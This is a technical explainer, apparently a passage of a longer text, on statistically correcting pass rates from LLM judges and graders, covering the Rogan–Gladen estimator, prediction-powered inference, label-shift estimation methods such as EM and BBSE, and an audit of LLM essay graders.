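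None of these studies tests the likelihood-ratio result directly. Such a test would involve training a Bradley–Terry model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using a few labeled solutions per problem to fix the constant, and checking the resulting probabilities against correctness for policies with different base rates. Math problems with known answers would make correctness easy to check.

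## How can a pass rate reported by an automated judge be corrected?

A short formula converts a judge's pass rate into an estimate of true accuracy, if people have measured how often the judge passes correct responses and how often it passes incorrect ones. The formula still works if the responses used for those measurements had a different share of correct responses. But the estimate is very noisy when the judge is weak, and it can be badly wrong when the judge's error rates differ from one model to another.

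### How a judge distorts the pass rate

Let θ be the true accuracy of the model whose responses the judge grades. Adding up the correct and incorrect responses that pass gives, on average,

pass rate = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR = FPR + J·θ

For the example judge from earlier, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the pass rate is 0.3 + 0.6θ:

| True accuracy | 0% | 10% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
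| Reported pass rate | 30% | 36% | 60% | 66% | 75% | 84% | 90% |

The judge's pass rate is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it. At 75%, the judge passes as many incorrect responses as it fails correct ones. In general, the pass rate equals the true accuracy θ when θ = FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR).

The judge also makes models look more alike. If two models have true accuracies of 50% and 60%, their reported pass rates differ by only 6 points when J is 0.6, because the pass rate changes by J points for each point of true accuracy. Collot and colleagues argue for J because a judge with a higher J preserves more of the real difference between two models.

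Grading more responses narrows the error bars around the pass rate but doesn't correct its bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated this judge on 1,000 responses at 21 levels of true accuracy. At all but a few of those levels, a 95% confidence interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for θ gives

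θ = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the example judge reports a pass rate of 36%, the estimated true accuracy is (0.36 − 0.30)/0.60, or 10%.

The Rogan–Gladen formula can be written as a matrix inversion. A confusion matrix lists the shares of correct responses that the judge passes and fails, and the same shares for incorrect responses. Multiplying this matrix by the true shares of correct and incorrect responses gives the overall shares passed and failed, and the formula reverses that multiplication. The method also works with more than two categories, but the corrected estimates are less precise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated a judge that rates 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and avoids extreme ratings. The true number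 of "weak accept" papers was 250. The judge's raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count averaged 265, but the correction raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8.

To use the formula, a team needs a labeled set (called a calibration set in the literature) of responses that both people and the judge have graded. The formula uses this set only to measure TPR and FPR, so its base rate doesn't matter under label shift. For example, a team can measure both rates on a balanced set and then correct the pass rate of a model that is right 10% of the time.

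The uncertainty can be large. If n is the number of responses the judge grades, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses in the labeled set, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / J²

where p is the pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 360 of 1,000 responses, and the labeled set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses. The estimate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about 14 points either way. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the FPR term, because most of the model's responses are incorrect and the team has measured the judge on only 100 of that kind.

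*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore recommends labeling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many more labels of each class to collect. In this example, the paper's rule would assign about 150 of the 200 labels to incorrect responses, which would cut the margin to 12 points.

The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the example judge reported a pass rate of 25%, the estimate would be −8%. The usual practice is to replace a negative estimate with zero, but a pass rate well below the FPR suggests that the measured FPR doesn't apply to these responses.

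### Prediction-powered inference and label shift

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the pass rate without using TPR or FPR. It measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy on the labeled set, then subtracts that amount from the pass rate on the unlabeled responses. When 10% of responses are correct, the example judge passes 36%, so subtracting the 26-point excess gives the correct figure of 10%.

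A later version, PPI++, starts from the accuracy of the labeled set and adjusts it:

estimate = labeled accuracy + λ × (pass rate on unlabeled responses − pass rate on labeled responses)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance.

Both versions assume that the labeled and unlabeled responses come from the same population. If half of the labeled responses are correct, the example judge reports 60% on them and overstates accuracy by only 10 points. PPI then subtracts 10 from 36 and reports 26% for a model whose true accuracy is 10%. Under label shift, its bias is

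(1 − J) × (labeled accuracy − θ)

The next table compares the methods for this model, with 1,000 responses that only the judge has graded and 200 labeled responses. The margins come from the standard variance formulas, assuming that the labeled set is a random sample of the model's responses.

| Method | Estimate if 10% of the labeled set is correct | 95% margin | Estimate if 50% of the labeled set is correct |
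|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 36% | ±3.0 points | 36% |
| Labels alone | 10% | ±4.2 points | 50% |
| PPI | 10% | ±7.0 points | 26% |
| PPI++ | 10% | ±3.9 points | 37.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | ±11.4 points | 10% |

With a balanced labeled set, the PPI++ estimate is further from the truth than the raw pass rate. PPI++ gives little weight to the scores of a judge this weak, so the estimate stays close to the labeled set's accuracy of 50%.

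*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested this with the same judge. The true accuracy was fixed at 50% for the unlabeled responses and varied from 25% to 75% for the 200 labeled ones. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased when averaged over 10,000 simulations. By the bias formula above, PPI would be off by 10 points at either end of the range. The paper also included a method that uses the labeled set to estimate how likely a passed or failed response is to be correct, then applies those probabilities to the unlabeled verdicts. This fails because both probabilities change with the base rate.

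Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the PPI++ formula is unbiased under label shift only if λ equals 1/J, in which case it becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the example judge, 1/J is 1.67, so the corrected pass rate is 50% + 1.67 × (36% − 60%) = 10%. Any method that uses labels from a population with a different base rate has to amplify the judge's signal in this way, which also amplifies the noise.

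### When the populations match

If the labeled set is a random sample of the responses in question, there is little reason to use Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in this case PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also prove that, for binary verdicts and large samples, PPI++ has the lowest variance of any standard estimator.

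They tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and a random 10% of them formed the labeled set. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

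However, these judges probably added very little. Averaging the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula. Similarly, in the table above, PPI++ improves on labels alone by only 0.3 points, and ordinary PPI does worse than labels alone.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when a judge with a Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the same number of labels to score the model's responses directly. Even with unlimited verdicts, a judge that is equally good on correct and incorrect responses needs a J above 0.71, or a TPR and specificity above 85%, to beat direct labeling. With a J of 0.8, such a judge beats direct labeling only if the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. The example judge never meets these conditions. Neither did any of the seven judges that the paper tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons, including Claude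 Opus 4.6, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

A team that can label a random sample of the responses it wants to evaluate should do so and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is for teams that already have a labeled set with a different mix of correct and incorrect responses from the ones they are evaluating, or that want to reuse one labeled set many times.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) improves somewhat on estimates from small labeled sets by restricting the judge's TPR and FPR to plausible ranges based on the labeled data, and estimating them together with the model's failure rate. A "positive" here is a failure, so the FPR is the share of good responses that the judge flags. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when responses were also grouped by the judge's confidence.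 Since this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, that is like having up to about 10% or 40% more labels. Fixing the rates at slightly wrong values is riskier, because it leaves a bias that more data can't remove. When failures are rare, a wrong FPR distorts the estimate more than a wrong TPR. The method also assumes that the labeled and unlabeled responses come from the same population, so it doesn't solve label shift.

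Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a new model is more accurate than a baseline. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) gives a test for this that is valid under label shift. For each new batch of human labels and judge verdicts, the test fits a predictor to the human labels, applies it to the responses that only the judge has graded, and compares the result with data simulated at the baseline's accuracy. A team can check the results after every batch and stop when the evidence is strong enough, without raising the chance of a false alarm. This holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, as long as the simulation reproduces the judge's error rates.

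### Weak judges and small differences

The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate has J² in the denominator, so cutting J from 0.6 to 0.2 makes the margin of error roughly three times as wide. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with TPR and specificity both at 0.6 (J = 0.2), Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

Correcting a pass rate can therefore make things worse. At a true accuracy of 75%, the example judge's raw pass rate is already right on average, and the correction only adds noise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found a similar problem when ranking six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes as the labeled set:

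| Judge | Splits with the right ranking, raw | Splits with the right ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes labeled | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped with the two judges whose raw rankings were usually wrong. But with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it almost halved the success rate until the labeled set was four times as large.

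Gemini-3-Flash's error rates almost certainly differed between the models it judged, because its raw ranking was wrong in all 100 splits. If a judge had the same TPR and FPR for every model, a higher true win rate would always mean a higher expected pass rate, and the raw ranking would be wrong only by chance.

### Sharing one correction between two models

Reusing one labeled set for several models reduces labeling costs. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on two models' outputs, the FPR cancels when their pass rates are subtracted, and the true difference is the difference in reported pass rates divided by J. With the example judge, a reported gap of 6 points corresponds to a true gap of 6/0.6 = 10 points.

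Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. Fiedler used one third of the questions for labels and the rest for testing. For the shared correction, Fiedler labeled only Qwen's responses, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one with no labels yet.

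On 717 biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. The accuracy estimates, which are medians over resampled data, were as follows:

| Method | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
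| Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

Gemma was slightly better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The raw pass rates already ranked Gemma below Qwen, because the judge failed 25% of Gemma's correct responses and only 1% of Qwen's. Dividing the gap by Qwen's J of 0.38 then made it 2.6 times as large.

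Fiedler derives the error from using Qwen's rates on Gemma's responses:

bias = [θ × (difference in TPR) + (1 − θ) × (difference in FPR)] / J

where θ is Gemma's accuracy, the differences are Gemma's rates minus Qwen's, and J is Qwen's. This comes to −46 points, which accounts for most of the 52-point error in Gemma's corrected accuracy.

Correcting each model's pass rate with its own error rates didn't make the comparison reliable. The Rogan–Gladen interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points, and even Qwen's corrected accuracy was 14 points too low. Qwen's error rates predict a pass rate of 88%, but the judge passed 82.6% of the test responses, and dividing that 5-point discrepancy by a J of 0.38 made it 14 points. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and the true value was just below its interval of +6 to +24 points.

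J may be low partly because the labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct, while the judge also had to assess the reasoning. If the judge failed a response that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, the judge's measured TPR would drop.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference, before sharing a correction between them. An interval that excludes zero, as it did in biology, is a clear warning against sharing, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On the math questions, the difference in J for the same judge was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.3 points higher than the other model's, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

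Checking J for each model also requires labels for each model, which removes much of the saving. If those labels cover a random sample of each model's responses, the team can use PPI++ instead. Sharing makes more sense once a team has checked that a judge's error rates are stable across several similar models and wants to evaluate more such models.

### A judge that flags nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an agent that takes food and drink orders and an automated quality gate that was supposed to catch its failures. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. (The three work for the company behind the agent.)

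Here a "positive" is a defect. When the gate flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives −FPR/J, which is zero or negative for any gate better than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a flag rate of zero cannot bound the true defect rate without independent human data.

The underlying problem was the gate's unknown TPR, which could have been zero. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations, so its long-run flag rate is probably below 3%. If human labels had shown that the gate catches 90% of defective conversations, the true defect rate would probably be below about 3.3%. At a TPR of 20%, the upper limit would be 15%, and at a TPR of zero there would be no limit.

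This case is weaker evidence against LLM judges than it first appears, because the gate didn't use the judge's quality scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the gate again flagged nothing, while the LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of them. Those notes could serve as verdicts if people measured how often they were right.

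For gates that do flag something, Zhang and colleagues show how much the estimated defect rate depends on the false positive rate (FPR). If a gate flags 10% of conversations and has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.2, the true defect rate is 50% if the FPR is zero and 33% if it is 5%. These figures are only illustrative, because they didn't measure the FPR and their TPR of about 0.2 is the share of recurring defect patterns caught, not individual defects.

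### Choosing a judge

Collot and colleagues used 100,000 simulated scenarios to test their recommendation to choose judges by balanced accuracy. In each scenario, they chose one of three judges to rank five models by how often the models misbehaved. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for this task 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew the judges' true and false positive rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many judges were no better than chance. The advantage could differ among judges that a team would seriously consider.

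J measures how much of a real difference survives in the verdicts, but not how noisy the verdicts are. The number of responses needed to detect a small difference between two models is proportional to p(1 − p)/J², where p is the share that the judge flags. This matters in an example from the same paper, in which 20% of responses have the behavior that two judges are supposed to flag:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
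|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.025 | 0 |
| J | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Share of responses flagged | 7% | 4% |
| p(1 − p)/J² | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because its J is higher. But A would need about a third more responses than B to detect the same small difference, because its false positives add noise. With a very large number of responses, this noise stops mattering, and the main concern is whether the error rates are the same for every model. Collot and colleagues assume they are, but this was false in Fiedler's biology example.

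J also leaves out precision, which depends on the base rate. If the behavior appeared in 2% of responses, A's precision would fall from 0.71 to 0.17, while B's would stay at 1.00. At either base rate, B is much better for collecting individual examples of the behavior, even though it finds slightly fewer of them.

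## How can scores be corrected when the deployed base rate is unknown?

A developer who doesn't know the deployed base rate can estimate it from the grader's scores on unlabeled deployed responses and use that estimate to correct each score. This works only if label shift holds, and the most precise methods also require a grader that was calibrated in training. Labeling 30 to 100 deployed responses is often safer, because the developer can then detect a constant error in the scores whatever its cause.

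### One constant if the base rate is known

Sometimes the developer knows the base rate, for example because people have just graded a random sample of the policy's answers. The developer can then use the odds formula to correct the scores, which means adding the same constant to the log-odds of each one.

This correction also requires the training base rate, which the makers of a downloaded grader may not have published. The developer can instead find the constant that makes the average corrected score equal the deployed base rate. If the grader was calibrated in training and label shift holds, this constant is the same as the one calculated from the two base rates. This method also corrects any constant bias the grader already had. *Shift Happens* proposes adjustments of this kind for classifiers in general, with a guarantee that they reduce the loss on test data if the class distribution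 is known exactly.

### Estimating the base rate from unlabeled scores

Suppose a grader was trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, is calibrated on that data, and gives only two scores, 0.75 and 0.125. The deployed base rate is unknown, but 36% of deployed responses score 0.75 and 64% score 0.125. The average score is 0.35, so correct responses are probably rarer than in training. But 0.35 overestimates the deployed base rate, because the scores are calibrated for a base rate of 50%.

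Saerens and colleagues remove that assumption gradually, with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts from the training base rate and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every score with the odds formula, as if the current estimate were the deployed base rate.
2. Average the corrected scores. The average becomes the new estimate.

| Current estimate | 0.75 becomes | 0.125 becomes | New estimate |
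|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.10 |

The algorithm stops at 0.10, where the average of the corrected scores equals the estimate. Convergence is slow because each update near the end removes only 14% of the remaining error. The estimate is 0.12 after ten updates and takes about 20 to round to 0.10.

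EM is looking for the base rate π that makes the observed scores most likely. For a calibrated grader, that is the π that maximizes

Σ log [π · s/π_train + (1 − π) · (1 − s)/(1 − π_train)]

where the sum runs over the deployed responses and s is each one's original score. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this function is concave, so EM can't get stuck on a local peak, and a standard optimizer can find the same answer faster.

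This grader is another form of the example judge from earlier sections. In its training data, 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones score 0.75, so the Rogan–Gladen estimator also gives a base rate of 10%. EM and Rogan–Gladen always agree when there are only two possible scores, unless Rogan–Gladen gives an impossible value below 0 or above 1. EM stays within that range because it averages probabilities.

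When a verifier gives more than two possible scores, EM can use information that is lost when the scores are converted to verdicts. Verifier B from the table of 100 responses gives four possible scores. Suppose its score distributions for correct and incorrect responses are known exactly, and 1,000 unlabeled responses come from a policy with a 20% base rate. The 95% margin on the estimated base rate is then 4.1 points with EM and 4.5 with verdicts that use a cut-off of 0.5. This gain is modest, equivalent to grading about 24% more responses.

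Developers often sample many responses per problem, so they could also run EM on each problem separately. But with 64 responses to one problem, the estimated base rate would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and the label shift assumption would have to hold within that problem.

### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need calibrated scores, called black-box shift estimation (BBSE). It estimates a weight for each class, equal to the class's share in deployment divided by its share in training. For the two-score grader, the training data splits into four groups:

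| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 0.75 | 45% | 15% |
| Scored 0.125 | 5% | 35% |

Label shift multiplies the "correct" column by one weight, w₁, and the "incorrect" column by another, w₀. The rows then have to add up to the shares seen in deployment:

0.45·w₁ + 0.15·w₀ = 0.36

0.05·w₁ + 0.35·w₀ = 0.64

The solution is w₁ = 0.2 and w₀ = 1.8, so the deployed base rate is 0.2 × 50% = 10%. With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen estimator written with weights. In general, w = C⁻¹μ, where C is the table of training shares and μ lists the share of each output in deployment.

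Besides enough data, BBSE needs label shift to hold, every class that occurs in deployment to occur in the labeled data, and C to be invertible. For a pass/fail grader, C is invertible whenever Youden's J isn't zero. BBSE works even if the grader is biased or overconfident, because C records how the grader actually behaves.

Under the same conditions, the base rate has changed if and only if the distribution of the grader's outputs has changed. Lipton and colleagues use this to detect shift without labels, by running a standard statistical test on the outputs from training and deployment. Here the test would compare 60% of scores at 0.75 in training with 36% in deployment. (If label shift doesn't hold, a difference could have other causes.)

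Inverting C is risky when the grader is weak or data is scarce. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, and the deployed base rate is still 50%, as in training. By chance, 55 of 100 deployed responses could easily pass, and inverting C would then give an estimated base rate of 100%.

In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) reduce this problem by pulling the weights toward 1, which means no shift. Their method, RLLS, penalizes large shifts when it solves for the weights, then multiplies the estimated shift by a factor λ between 0 and 1. A λ of 0.2 alone would turn the estimate of 100% into 60%. But RLLS also understates real shifts. If the base rate had fallen from 50% to 10%, the same λ would turn a correct estimate of 10% into 42%.

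Azizzadenesheli and colleagues derive a rule for λ that applies the estimated shift in full if there is enough deployed data and ignores it otherwise. For a shift from 50% to 10% and 1,000 labeled training responses, the rule requires about a dozen deployed responses with the example judge (J = 0.6) and about 2,300 with the weak one (J = 0.1). The rule leaves out logarithmic factors, so the difference between the judges is more informative than either number alone. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for adapting classifiers to new data, uses RLLS by default to estimate class shares.

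BBSE and RLLS were designed to retrain the classifier with the estimated weights. Alexandari and colleagues avoid retraining, partly because such weights work less well than expected in deep networks. The odds formula can use the same estimate to correct the existing scores if they are calibrated.

Like Rogan–Gladen, inversion can produce negative shares. Sipka and colleagues instead search for the most likely shares among those that are possible. With two classes, this is the same as cutting the estimate off at 0 or 1, but with more classes it is better justified than setting negative shares to zero.

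### EM needs a bias term

EM's weakness is that it treats every score as a calibrated probability. Suppose the two-score grader were overconfident, with log-odds twice as large as they should be, and gave 0.90 and 0.02 instead of 0.75 and 0.125. EM would then estimate a base rate of 29% instead of the true 10%. With even more extreme scores, its estimate would be 36%, the share of scores that are high.

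A constant bias can cause larger errors. Suppose the grader doubled the odds it assigned to every response, so that its scores were 0.86 and 0.22. EM would then estimate a base rate of 76% on fresh data with the training base rate of 50%, and 38% on the deployed responses. BBSE would still estimate both base rates correctly, because it would measure the biased grader's confusion matrix.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that EM's estimate converges to the true class shares if the scores are calibrated on the training population and the confusion matrix is invertible. A calibrated grader doesn't have to be accurate, but if it gives every response the same score, its confusion matrix isn't invertible.

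One remedy is to calibrate the grader on held-out training data before running EM. Temperature scaling would fix the overconfident grader but not the one with a constant bias, so Alexandari and colleagues add bias terms to it, which fixes both.

They tested the combination on image classifiers whose test sets had different class frequencies from the training data. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, under the most severe shift. They used 8,000 labeled images for calibration and 8,000 unlabeled test images. The errors are mean squared errors of the class weights, multiplied by 1,000.

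| Calibration | ECE before the shift | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.0% | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling with bias terms | 0.9% | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

EM was by far the worst of the three without calibration, but the best when calibration included bias terms. Temperature scaling improved the ECE almost as much as the bias-corrected version, but it barely helped EM. The ECE in this experiment covers only the class with the highest predicted probability, so it can miss a systematic bias toward some classes. A low ECE measured this way isn't enough to show that a grader is calibrated well enough for EM.

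As a partial safeguard against biased scores, Alexandari and colleagues also set EM's training base rate to the classifier's average score for each class on held-out training data, instead of the class's true share. EM then correctly estimates no shift when there is none, even if the scores are biased. In a test on photographs of diabetic eye disease, using the true shares after temperature scaling cut accuracy by about 65 percentage points, while using the average scores raised it by 2.2. When the calibration included bias terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 points with either base rate.

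The safeguard doesn't make biased scores safe under a real shift. The grader that doubles all odds has an average training score of 0.60. When EM uses this average as its input, it estimates that the share of correct responses has fallen to 0.375 times its training value, which implies a base rate of 19%, almost twice the true 10%.

Garg and colleagues confirmed that calibrated EM does better than BBSE and RLLS, with a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower depending on the size of the shift. When they replaced each score with the average accuracy of the corresponding verdict, maximum likelihood did only about as well as BBSE. The advantage therefore comes from the detail in the scores, not from how EM fits them, so a grader that outputs only verdicts doesn't benefit.

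EM isn't always the best choice, even with good calibration. In Alexandari and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RLLS had lower error than EM when the shift was mild and data was plentiful. Sipka and colleagues report that their constrained version of matrix inversion beat calibrated EM in most of their tests. For a binary grader with a reasonable J, the choice of method probably matters less than whether the scores are biased.

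### Intervals and incremental updates

A single estimate of the base rate doesn't show its uncertainty, which may be large. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) treats the base rate, the TPR and the FPR as unknown and computes a probability distribution over all three, given the labeled and unlabeled counts.

The Bayesian method gives sensible answers where inversion fails. Suppose a team measured the example judge on 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses, and the judge then passed 25% of 1,000 deployed responses. Rogan–Gladen gives a base rate of −8%. If every base rate was equally plausible beforehand, the Bayesian method puts 95% of the probability on base rates below about 8%. If the judge's J were zero, the distribution would stay as wide as it started, because the verdicts would contain no information about the base rate. In Ziegler and Czyż's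 simulations, the method's single best estimates were usually about as accurate as BBSE's, so its main benefit is the interval.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* describes a method called LEIP, which replaces EM's averages with counts. LEIP starts with the items the classifier is most confident about and counts how many the classifier assigns to each class. It then goes through the rest in order of decreasing confidence, correcting each item's scores using the class shares counted so far and adding the item to the count for its most likely class. Finally, it reclassifies every item using the final shares.

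LEIP had lower errors than EM and RLLS on two image datasets when the classifier was calibrated with bias terms. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 labeled images and a severe shift, the mean squared errors (again multiplied by 1,000) were 2.1 for LEIP, 3.2 for EM and 4.7 for RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS had the lowest error, at 5.3, compared with 12.6 for LEIP and 14.1 for EM.

These results may not carry over to graders. LEIP assumes an accurate classifier, since it assigns each item entirely to one class. For the two-score grader, it would assign all responses with the same score to the same class in the last pass, so it could estimate 0%, 36% or 100%, but not 10%. EM can estimate 10% because it counts a response with a corrected score of 0.25 as a quarter of a correct one.

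In the same paper, correcting the classifier's scores with the estimated shares raised accuracy slightly under severe shift and did not change it significantly under milder shifts. Average recall across classes fell under severe shift because the corrected classifier favored the common classes. A grader corrected for a low base rate will likewise pass fewer correct responses at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which is undesirable if missing a correct response is worse than passing an incorrect one.

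### Refitting on a few labeled responses

Unlabeled data can't reveal whether the scores are wrong for some reason other than the base rate. A small random sample of deployed responses, labeled by people, can. The usual way to use it is to fit a logistic regression to the labels:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The developer can fix the slope b at 1 and fit only the intercept a, or fit both. Refitting the intercept corrects for a change in base rate or any other constant error in the log-odds. Refitting the slope as well corrects scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Neither method improves the AUC. If different kinds of problem need different constants, the developer has to fit each kind separately.

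Fitting the intercept alone takes fewer labels. For verifier B and a policy with a 20% base rate, the correct intercept is −1.39. With 100 random labels, its 95% margin is about 0.62, equivalent to an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points in the base rate. If the developer also fits the slope, the slope's margin is about 0.42, so the data could hardly distinguish a slope of 1 from one of 0.7. Label shift doesn't change the slope, so a developer who trusts the label shift assumption can fit the slope on plentiful training data and use the scarce deployed labels only for the intercept.

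The labeled sample doesn't have to be random, as long as the developer selects responses by score and not by correctness. Labels are most informative about the intercept when the true chance of being correct is close to 50%. For verifier B, 100 labels from the row with a score of 0.73, where 40% of responses are correct, give about as precise an estimate of the intercept as 240 random labels. But labels from a single row provide no information about the slope, and the intercept estimate would be misleading if that row were unusual.

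For the same verifier, EM's estimate had a margin of error of 4.1 points with 1,000 unlabeled responses, compared with 6 points for the estimate from 100 labels. Labels are therefore worth collecting mainly because an estimate based on them doesn't assume label shift. If the two estimates differ by much more than their margins, the scores are probably miscalibrated or label shift doesn't hold.

### An audit of LLM essay graders

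*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much error a constant correction can remove and what error remains. Twelve language models each graded 977 Brazilian student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays already had human scores from practice websites. A grader that is equally harsh on every essay has the same kind of error as a verifier with the wrong prior, since a single constant would fix it, although an essay grade isn't a probability and the models hadn't been trained on a particular base rate of good essays.

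The models differed greatly in harshness. On average, Llama 3.3 70B graded 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve models fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score changes neither correlation nor AUC, so a developer choosing a grader by correlation would not see the difference in harshness.

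Sunkavalli then used some of the human-scored essays as anchors to correct each grader and measured the remaining error on other essays. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over the models.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Constant and scale | 100 | 154 |
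| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

No correction brought the error below 154, so these methods could reduce it by at most 37 points. Adding a constant achieved about two thirds of that reduction with ten anchors and more than three quarters with 30. Fitting the scale as well helped slightly, though the difference was too small to be sure of with so few anchors. Matching the whole distribution overfitted and did worse than adding a constant.

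The remaining error is large because the models' scores differ from the human scores on individual essays. Grading the same essay again with the same model doesn't help much, since the model mostly repeats its first score. Some of the difference may also come from errors in the human scores.

A harsh grader can be a better choice than its uncorrected error suggests. Before any correction, Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the twelve graders, 243 points, compared with 183 for Llama 3.3. If adding a constant to each grader's scores removed its average offset, the error would fall to about 153 points for Sonnet and 181 for Llama, making Sonnet one of the best graders in the group.

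But the errors weren't perfectly constant. Relative to the human scores, the models graded the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Sunkavalli cautions that noise in the human scores exaggerates this compression. In a check on four sets of English essays, each graded by two trained people, two sets showed the same compression, one showed none and one showed the reverse. Where the scale is compressed, a constant correction is too large for some essays and too small for others, so a slope is worth fitting.

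A corrected grader can still make many mistakes near a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Adding a constant to its scores, based on 100 anchors, reduced the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make such decisions unassisted.

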